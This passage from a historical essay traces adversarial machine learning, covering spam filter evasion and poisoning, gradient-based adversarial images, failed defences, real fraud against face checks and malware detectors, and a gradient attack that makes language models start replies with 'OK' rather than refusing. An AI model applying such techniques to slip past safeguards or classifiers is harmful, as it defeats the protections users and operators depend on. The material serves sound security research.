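Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could find out about a filter. Their attacker can't see the word scores, but he can send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones get through. He starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. He only needs to find an accepted message that is close to the advertisement he wants to send, which he can do without reconstructing the filter.

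Lowd and Meek's method starts with a message the filter accepts and changes it step by step towards the advertisement. At each step the attacker undoes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps the change if the filter still accepts the message. He stops when no such change is left. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any filter that adds up scores for the words present, the final message has at most twice as many altered words as the best possible one, provided that every alteration counts equally. The number of test messages grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the vocabulary.

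To test this on real data, they trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled by hand. One used naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, which also adds up word scores but chooses them differently. An attacker who tried only the 1,000 most common English words in the mail needed a median of about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and altered a median of 34 words. Against the maximum entropy model, the medians were about 10,000 test messages and 12 words. More than half the time, the message he found altered at most 17% more words than necessary. Some runs took far more test messages, including one with a full dictionary that took nearly 6.5 million. The attack could not begin in 16% of attempts against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy model, because no exchange of words between the two messages changed the filter's decision. The medians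 exclude these failures.

A typical attack thus took about as many messages as Graham-Cumming had sent himself, or a few times more. That is far too much effort to reach one person's inbox, but it could be little effort per user when spread over all of Hotmail's users, who shared one filter. Lowd and Meek expected the incentive to defeat classifiers to grow as more people used them. However, their filters did not change while the attacker experimented, and they left open whether what he had learned would still be useful after the filter was next retrained.

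### Attacks on the training itself

All of these attacks leave the filter's training alone, but a filter that keeps learning from new mail is partly learning from its enemies. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up a taxonomy that makes room for this. It classifies an attack by its influence, by the kind of harm it does and by how specific it is. A *causative* attack changes what the system learns, while an *exploratory* one only probes or exploits what it has already learned. An *integrity* attack gets something harmful accepted, and an *availability* attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Either can be *targeted* at one message or *indiscriminate*. In Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), *The security of machine learning*, the same group gave an example from spam for each combination, roughly as follows:

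| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: legitimate mail doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causative | Send harmless mail with the vocabulary of a coming spam campaign | Send spam full of ordinary words |
| Exploratory | Disguise the spam | Flood an inbox |

In their example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order treats these as the same message. If the user marks the harmless message as legitimate, the filter learns to accept the advertisement. Causative attacks like this are now usually called poisoning. Nearly all the tricks that Graham-Cumming found in real mail in 2003 were exploratory attacks on integrity, also called evasion.

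People at the time used "poisoning" more loosely. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a common criticism of statistical filters, that spammers could "poison" them by inserting random words into spam. This is only evasion unless the user marks the message as spam and the filter learns from the added words.

POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence, so Guillion and Graham-Cumming could get a spam message past it by adding the word "one" 1,000 times. In the user's mail, "one" was only slightly more typical of legitimate messages than of spam (0.54 against 0.46), and each copy lowered the message's spam score by about 0.14. The 1,000 copies lowered it by 143. The message had started less than 9 above the line between legitimate mail and spam, so about 60 copies would have been enough.

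When POPFile let through a message containing "one" 1,000 times and the user marked it as spam, the filter added all 1,000 appearances to its record of spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three more messages stuffed with "thanks", "next" and "end", and marked them as spam. POPFile then blocked a friendly note that thanked the recipient and wished him a nice weekend. To prevent this, the program only had to limit how often it counted a word in one message. Some other filters, including SpamBayes, already counted each word once per message.

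That didn't make SpamBayes safe. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, reported an attack that used each word only once but used nearly all of them. The attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter then associates the whole language with spam. Before it smooths the result, SpamBayes scores a word by comparing how often it appears in the two kinds of mail:

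score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 20 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17, a sign of legitimate mail. After the filter learns from 101 attack messages as spam, the word appears in 121 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.54. The scores of rarer words change even more. A colleague's surname that had appeared in five legitimate messages and no spam goes from 0 to 0.95. Rare words like this make a personal filter hard to evade, but in this attack they do the most damage, because SpamBayes judges a message by its most extreme words.

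The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, were added to 10,000 ordinary ones. The attacker took the 90,000 words used in the attack from internet discussion groups, which worked better than a dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues thought most people would stop using a filter that made so many errors, and would then see all the spam it had been blocking.

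They also tested a targeted version. A dishonest contractor, for example, could try to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid by sending the customer spam containing the competitor's name and products. The attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails when the attacker sent 300 such messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target.

The 1% is a little misleading, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged, because each attack message was enormous. Twice that number of attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the ordinary mail combined. At Guillion and Graham-Cumming's rate of about 58 kilobytes for 10,000 words, each one would have been about half a megabyte of vocabulary.

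The defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares how well they classify other mail. In a first small experiment, it identified every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It did not work against the contractor's attack, because that attack harms only one future email, so tests on existing mail cannot detect the damage.

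On 20 April 2008 Justin Mason, a developer of the SpamAssassin filter, pointed the SpamBayes mailing list to the study. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) wrote that it was very similar to a 2004 technical report he had co-authored, and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how large the messages had to be, and suggested that it might be worth adding RONI anyway. This is one person's observation, but he was well placed to make it. Anyone who looked would have noticed messages containing a whole dictionary, though a contractor's attack on a single customer would have been much easier to miss.

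The economics make his observation believable. A spammer who disguises his own message profits the same day, while one who poisons a filter has to send huge messages, wait for the victim to train on them, and hope that the victim then gives up on filtering. If it works, every other spammer benefits as much as he does without doing any of the work. SpamBayes had enough users to attack, with more than 700,000 downloads by then, and poisoning plainly worked in the laboratory, but attackers could make the same money more easily by disguising their messages.

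Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, reported that adding random words or passages from books had proved a waste of time for spammers, and that nearly every recent attack exploited the parser, the part of the filter that splits a message into words. For instance, spammers sent their text as a picture, so that there were no words to count. Zdziarski wasn't sure that they had chosen the parser deliberately, but it was a good choice. It followed fixed rules that its programmer had written and that were the same in every copy, whereas users had trained their filters on different mail, so a word that one filter counted as a sign of legitimate mail might carry no weight in another.

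## Image classifiers, 2013 to 2022

Unlike spam filters, image classifiers had hardly anyone attacking them for gain. By about 2013 the best ones were very accurate, and researchers went on to write thousands of papers about fooling them. But most of the networks in this research only sorted standard collections of pictures, such as ImageNet or MNIST (a set of small handwritten digits), so nobody's money or safety depended on the answers.

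### Two discoveries in 2013

Lowd and Meek's spammer had to find a filter's weak words by trial and error. In 2013 two groups showed that an attacker with a copy of a model can calculate the most useful changes instead. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered a classifier that gives each file x a score g(x) and flags the file as malicious unless the score is negative. The attacker starts with a malicious file x⁰ and looks for

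the x with the lowest g(x), provided that d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much he has changed the file and d_max is the most he can change. He first calculates the gradient of g, which is a list of slopes, one for each feature of the file. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. He takes a small step in the opposite direction, recalculates the slopes and repeats.

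Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors that judged PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in their internal structure. Material is easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking the file, so they only let the attacker raise the counts. Before the attack, the detectors classified almost all the test files correctly. One detector was linear, which means it added up weighted counts much as a spam filter does, and adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded it. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no copy of the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files that the real one had labelled.

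That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in networks that recognise photographs. Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, they searched for an altered photograph x′ that minimised

c × ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l).

The first term measures how much the two pictures differ, the second measures how far the network is from outputting l, and c sets the balance between them. People could not tell some of the altered pictures from the originals, but the network might classify an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

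*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio's group with the first gradient-based evasion attack. Goodfellow, who worked with Szegedy on the photograph study, considers the two discoveries concurrent. Biggio's paper came out first, but Goodfellow has a 2012 email that mentions Szegedy's results. Deep learning researchers paid far more attention to Szegedy's work because networks had only just become good enough at classifying photographs for such mistakes to be surprising.

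### Following the slope

Carlini explains the attack by comparing it with training in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Training changes the weights w to reduce the loss, while the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input x to increase it:

training: w ← w − η∇_w L

attack: x ← x + η∇ₓL

Here ∇_w L and ∇ₓL are the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights and the pixels, and η is the step size. Anyone who can train a model this way can therefore attack it. Ordinary software has no such slope, so people have to find its bugs one at a time.

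Szegedy's search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1. Every pixel then changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

Suppose a model distinguishes buses from ostriches using four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 1.5. A positive score means "bus" and a negative one means "ostrich". The picture in the table below is of a bus, and its score is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4. The usual loss for such a model is log(1 + e^(−score)) when the right answer is "bus", so the loss rises as the score falls. At this score, each slope is −0.40 times the pixel's weight. With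 ε = 0.1, the attack makes these changes:

| Weight | Slope of the loss | Original brightness | Altered brightness | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| +3 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| −2 | +0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The score falls by 0.8, from 0.4 to −0.4, and the model now answers "ostrich".

No single pixel made much difference, but all four changes pushed the score the same way. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the attack moves the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With weights as large as those in the example, changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, would move the score by about 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.2.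 A classifier can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail when an attacker makes calculated changes that are no larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear model that classified digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25, which people could still read easily. A much more accurate deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

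The linear model's result fits poorly with the explanation based on accuracy. Researchers noticed the weakness in accurate photograph networks, but much simpler models had it too. Simple models had been classifying handwritten digits fairly well since the 1990s, so researchers could have discovered the weakness long before 2013.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions did not lie in the same linear region, and that the network behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Communications of the ACM also reported that boosted trees, a highly non-linear kind of model, are easy to evade. The fast gradient sign method works well, but the original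 explanation for its success is probably wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Fooling a model from outside

Calculating these changes requires the model's slopes, which a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't reveal. But Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that an image made to fool one network often fooled others, even those with a different design or training data. An attacker can therefore calculate the changes on their own model and use them against someone else's.

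In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96% and 89% of the time. They started with 100 handwritten digits and had the hosted classifier label them. They trained a substitute model on those labels, used its gradients to create a variation of each digit, and had the new images labelled too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 800 images after three. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and sent the resulting images to the hosted classifier.

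The attacks were less alarming than their success rates suggest. Papernot and colleagues had trained both classifiers themselves, by uploading MNIST to services that build a model from a customer's data, so they did not attack a product that anyone relied on. The two models got about 8% of ordinary digits wrong, while a good network got less than 1% wrong. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, the simple linear method from the example of the 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. The attack also changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, which is easy to see.

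An experiment by Papernot and colleagues showed that keeping a model's workings secret gives little protection. Adding adversarial images to the training data didn't help either. After retraining a Google classifier this way, they built a new substitute model with another 800 queries and fooled the classifier 94% of the time.

Deep networks were harder to fool with adversarial examples made on another model. In a comparison of several types of model, examples made on logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87% of the time, but no other model's examples fooled the deep network more than 38% of the time. An attacker can do better by designing an image to fool several networks at once. Goodfellow's lecture includes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who did this with four networks that classify photographs and then tested the images on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and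 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network they held back.

Those attackers only wanted the model to make a mistake, whatever the wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Liu and colleagues also found that images designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on another model. This is a serious obstacle for an intruder trying to fool a face recognition system, but not for someone attacking a malware detector. The detector has only two answers, so any mistake about a malicious file gives the attacker the result he wants.

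Researchers still don't fully understand why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the cause lies in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the right label but mean nothing to people. Different networks learn to use the same patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns misleads all the networks.

### Training on the attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method for adversarial training, the defence that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) later built on. The network learns from each example in both its ordinary and its attacked form, so the training loss becomes

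½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)).

In adversarial training, the program recalculates the attacked version of each image as the network changes, so the network always trains against the current attack. This is practical only if the attack is fast, and Szegedy's search was too slow. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary digits, although later, stronger versions of the defence usually made networks less accurate on ordinary images.

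It was not a general solution, because the network had learned to resist only a one-step attack. An attacker who took many smaller steps could still fool it. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks against a multi-step attack instead. Their method looks for weights that minimise

the average over all examples of [ the largest L(x + δ) with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε ].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem and the rest is the defender's. The program can't find the largest loss exactly, so it uses the best attack available. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, this defence survived many attempts to break it.

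The defended network withstood attacks only under those rules, however. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, changed the background of each digit as much as they liked but left the digit unchanged. Anyone could still read the digits, but the defended network got every attacked one wrong. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before the network made a mistake was 6.

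Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing. He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the artificial problem of small pixel changes and also work on realistic attacks. Instead, the best defences trained models directly for that test, and the gains did not carry over to other kinds of change.

### Why most other defences failed

Many researchers looked for defences less demanding than adversarial training. Most of these defences failed because they made the model's gradients useless to the attacker without making its decisions any more secure, a flaw called gradient masking.

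The 2013 experiments on PDF files had already produced an accidental example. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the linear detector. Biggio and colleagues found that the search often stopped almost immediately because the network's output was nearly flat around many malicious files. Each slope in their network includes the factor g(1 − g), where g is an output between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, but at g = 0.9999 it is about 0.0001. A network whose output is very close to 0 or 1 therefore gives the attacker almost no slope to follow, even if a short step would cross the boundary. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the search found ways to evade the networks too.

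The best-known defence to fail was defensive distillation. A first network labels each image with probabilities instead of a single answer, and a second network learns from those probabilities. In May 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and others reported that fooling the second network took eight times as much distortion. By July, Carlini and David Wagner had broken the defence. They explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the earlier attack had failed for superficial reasons and needed only small changes to succeed. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence find out why existing attacks fail against it and test it against attacks designed specifically for it, now called adaptive attacks. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger general attacks and concluded that distillation offered limited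 value.

Over the next two years they and Anish Athalye did the same to many other defences. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, three of these studies showed that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. As with ALP, the defences had seemed stronger because they were tested against weak attacks.

One sign of a weak white-box attack is that it succeeds less often than a black-box one, since an attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever an outsider can. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported such results, which meant that the white-box attack's search had got stuck.

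Carlini gives a more extreme example, from a paper at a leading security conference. The defended model correctly classified 92% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When he ran the published attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy must be moving in the wrong direction, so he changed one character of the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

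By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. In 2020 a set of standard attacks called AutoAttack made it easier to compare defences fairly. The best results on CIFAR-10 up to then seemed to be improving steadily. Carlini says that accuracy would have reached about 90% four years later if the trend had continued, but that progress levelled off.

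RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists a 2019 model that gets 59.5% of the pictures right when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 index with only three of the leaderboard's results, lists 66.1% for a model from 2021 and 70.7% and 71.1% for two from 2023. These results may not be the records for their years, but they suggest slow progress. The best of these models still misclassifies almost three in ten attacked pictures, though people could easily recognise what they show.

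### Whether this was a security problem

An unsolved problem matters less if no attacker would ever exploit it, and Goodfellow thought that none currently would, at least with small changes to pixels. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that people can't see, but they didn't find a convincing example.

Their argument is mostly about what real attackers can do. In the standard game, the attacker receives a random picture and can alter it only very slightly. Real attackers usually choose their own starting point and can make large changes, as long as the result still serves their purpose. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches have to get past an image classifier that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and they have no reason to hide the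 change because their viewers don't mind it.

Papers on adversarial examples often mentioned a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Carmakers must prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow down. A driver could also alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and a court can. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph would defeat the human reviewer as well.

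In all these cases the attacker had an easier alternative, like the criminals who had no use for the elegant attack on card terminals. The research on small changes to images had made fooling a classifier almost effortless once someone had written the code. If difficulty had held attackers back, many should have appeared after 2014. Their absence suggests that there was too little to gain, and shows that high accuracy alone does not attract attackers.

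A few people did attack classifiers just for amusement. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, apparently without any knowledge of machine learning. Like Tay, the app counts slightly against the stakes reading.

Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was also vulnerable to an attacker who tries ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier. A company whose attackers were likely to be this unsophisticated would be safer without such a defence.

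Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a model should be harder to attack if it is wrong on a smaller share of all possible inputs. He argued that it also matters how easily an attacker can find the mistakes. The fast gradient sign method produces a vanishingly small share of possible images, but most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them, and anyone with a suitable substitute model can generate them on demand. He still valued research on small changes as basic research that might later be useful for security.

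Carlini had argued more strongly for starting early. In 2016 he told Communications of the ACM that researchers needed to think about attacks "as early as possible", because developers tend to add security to finished products, where it is easy to overlook something. According to Vaudano's notes on his later Berkeley lecture, Carlini said that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, would have been identical if the field had never existed. By Carlini's standard, security research matters when it changes what people who don't care about security do. His "basically no attacks" slide comes from the same lecture. These are a listener's notes, but in the abstract of another talk, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini similarly wrote that the attacks of the time were effective in academic settings but "are not seen as practical".

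The two positions are compatible, because studying attacks before anyone depends on a system can be sensible even if people first come to depend on a different kind of system. The researchers had prepared for attacks on cameras, but the first AI product with hundreds of millions of users was a chatbot.

### What carried over

The remark about GPT-4 refers to the model's builders, who got less out of the early work than attackers and testers did. *Making Adversarial ML Practical* itself promised attacks that would fool ChatGPT and PaLM, a Google language model, using adversarial examples that transfer from other models.

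According to Vaudano's notes, the first attack in Carlini's lecture was on a model that accepts both text and images. It alters an image by gradient descent, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done, until the model is very likely to begin its reply with "OK" instead of a refusal. An attacker can't make a small change to a word as they can to a pixel, so the text-only version uses gradients to pick out promising replacement words, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. Researchers ran it on Vicuna, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the resulting text also worked on commercial chatbots. Papernot and colleagues had used the same kind of transfer with handwritten digits.

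The methods also spread beyond language models. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces later attacks on PDF files, programs and photographs to the minimisation problem that Biggio and colleagues wrote down in 2013.

Defences carried over less well to language models. Adversarial training remained the best protection for images, but it protects only against changes the developer has specified in advance, and nobody can list every way to rephrase a question. Testing with adaptive attacks is more widely useful because it depends on what the attacker knows, not on the kind of input. But these tests are harder to run on language models. An image is either labelled correctly or not, whereas there is no formula for deciding whether an answer gives dangerous instructions. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works, but he doesn't think anyone can do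 the same for a language model.

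## Fraud, malware and face recognition systems before chatbots

While researchers were altering photographs by amounts too small to see, criminals were already defeating machine learning systems for money. They attacked systems that checked identities or blocked harmful files and web pages, and apparently took almost nothing from the research.

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, collects attacks on machine learning in a public database called ATLAS. An early version, MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, lists 11 cases as evidence that attacks had spread beyond academic experiments. But researchers or companies' own testers carried out most of them, so they mainly show that such attacks were possible. The clearest exception is a tax fraud in Shanghai.

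### The tax office's face check

Chinese companies document their payments with invoices issued through the State Taxation Administration, and a false invoice lets its buyer claim expenses it never had. To issue invoices, a company's representative had to pass a face check on a phone. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a criminal group bought strangers' personal details and sharp photographs on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent one of these videos to the face recognition system instead of its camera feed.

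Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. The ATLAS record, which the vulnerability database AVID (2023) reproduces, gives roughly this sum as the amount the fraudsters collected. That is probably a misunderstanding, because a seller of false invoices charges only part of the amount written on them.

The attack cost little. *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference by Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), listed black-market prices of $5 for a person's photographs and identity document, $300 for software with video lessons, and $250 for a prepared phone. At those prices, a beginner could start for $555. If the tax fraudsters' customers paid just 1% of the invoices' face value, the group took in about $760,000, more than a thousand times that starting cost.

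Some criminals didn't need the equipment because they could buy finished videos. A gang that police in Hefei broke up in April 2021 charged 2 to 10 yuan for each one, according to Xinyang Evening News' *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022). Face data alone sold online for as little as half a yuan, Chen (2020) reported in *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China*. The people behind the videos in the tax case had also helped others get past apps for payments, security and government services, as Yuan (2021) reported from a briefing by the Shanghai prosecutors. They could therefore spread the cost of working out the method over many customers.

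A face check of this kind has to establish that the face matches the one on record and that a live person is in front of the camera. The fraudsters' videos showed the right face, so a more accurate matching model would have accepted them too. They passed the test for a live person because the platform trusted whatever the phone sent it. This fits poorly with the accuracy reading of the claim about weak AI. Accuracy probably mattered indirectly, since a tax office would be unlikely to let an unreliable face check replace a clerk, but criminals were after the power to issue invoices.

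Other fraudsters used simpler methods. Sixth Tone (2020) reported the arrest of three men in Hubei who tricked children into giving up their parents' passwords for WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app. The men passed the face check with animated chat stickers made from the parents' selfies.

### An antivirus program and a video game

Researchers carried out the best-documented evasion of a commercial malware detector. Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make almost any malicious file look harmless to the program by appending text copied from a video game.

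Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers took apart a copy of Cylance's antivirus product and found a short list of programs that it treated as exceptions, including a popular game. They guessed that the developers had also trained the main model to be lenient towards that game. Adding the game's text to a known password-stealing tool raised the tool's score from −852 to +999 without changing what it did. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

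Spammers had added innocent words to their messages 16 years earlier for the same reason. They had to guess which words would get a message past a filter, whereas Skylight had the software it was attacking on its own computer. Anyone could buy the home edition, so in effect every customer had white-box access.

Skylight's researchers, who said they were not experts in AI, did skilled work to discover the bypass, but using it afterwards would have taken almost no skill. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official warning to users, gave a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The warning concluded that at either rate even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because they didn't have to rewrite their malware.

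Skylight stood to gain attention and customers from the trick. A criminal could have gained much more, but there is no public record of one using it. Skylight withheld the name of the game until September, and Cylance sent out a correction within three days of the announcement. Criminals also had an alternative, "packers", which are programs that scramble a file's contents so that scanners can't read them. Packers can be troublesome, as Skylight noted, but they work against many antivirus products, not only the one that the game's text fooled.

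Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the problem. But the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to evade the model. In September Skylight found that its method still worked on the home edition.

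### Phishing pages with blurred logos

Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, give a better idea of how criminals respond to a learned detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined pages that a security company's detector had trouble classifying. The detector used several image classifiers to look for features like logos and login forms, so in principle the attack methods from research on photographs applied to it directly.

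In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most popular targets, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to review 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

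The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks, and many combined several. In 25 the criminals had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred the logo, and in 20 they had cropped it. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. A few pages misspelt words that a detector might look for, such as "Passwrd" for "Password". Phishers had used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text in images. Each takes minutes in an image editor, and a single stolen bank password could bring in enough money to justify the work.

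Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these pages were unlikely to come from gradient calculations, though they admitted that nobody can prove how an attacker made an image. If gradient methods had produced 3% of such pages, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 5% chance of including none. Gradient methods were therefore probably rare among these pages, provided the two reviewers could recognise images made that way.

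The sample's bigger weakness is that it contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues had altered digits so that a deep network misclassified them with very high confidence. A phishing page that this detector misclassified with similar confidence would have passed as an ordinary website, and no analyst would have seen it.

### What researchers had left out

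Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked for technology companies, argued that researchers were wrong to study models alone, because an attacker faces the whole system that contains the model.

Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first checks for signs that a program is operating the account, the second for signs that the account is fake or stolen, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines a post's content, using the kind of model that researchers like to attack. A black-box attack that sends thousands of slightly different images would probably fail at the first layer. Spammers also can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a request to solve a puzzle the next.

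In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners used 320 queries, while the fourth-place team used 9,982. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the fourth-place team's effort was 31 times the winners'. But the winners were two specialists who submitted their last attempt on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The third-place team was one person who finished on day 12 after 608 queries, and the fourth-place team had probably automated most of its work. For a criminal who pays for skilled labour but can send queries for free, the winning attack may have been the most expensive of the three.

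Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks or defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth experimented on real systems, and 27% never mentioned costs or economics. The review covered only part of the field, but one would expect the most interest in real attackers at security conferences.

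They therefore recommend that a threat model cover every part of the system and estimate what an attack costs the attacker and a defence costs the defender. They also recommend that companies give academics access to realistic systems, that researchers publish their code, and that colleagues who find mistakes in the code learn from them rather than assign blame.

The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted in the same paper, made a similar point. He said that calculating an adversarial example takes little effort, but building a tool that produces many varied ones without a recognisable pattern takes a lot. He saw no reason to prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

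One survey offered more support for the academic research on attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry how much access outsiders had to their systems. They compared the answers with the access required for six well-studied kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and copying a model. Every kind was possible against at least some of the systems.

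However, researchers tended to assume that attackers had too much access. Only 4.1% of respondents had a system open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Almost 72% gave outsiders no access to their training data, but fewer than half of these avoided using public data, which an attacker might alter before the company collects it.

Grosse and colleagues also found that most black-box evasion attacks in their comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range, but about 24% had a higher limit or none, which would also allow an attack that needs 800 queries, like the one on the Amazon and Google classifiers in 2016. Another 36.5% allowed no queries at all.

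The survey measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Grosse and colleagues also asked how likely people were to notice an attack, but had to discard the answers because they were spread around the middle of the scale, as if people had been guessing. They warned that the real threat might be greater than they had measured, since respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about.

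### Managing without a robust model

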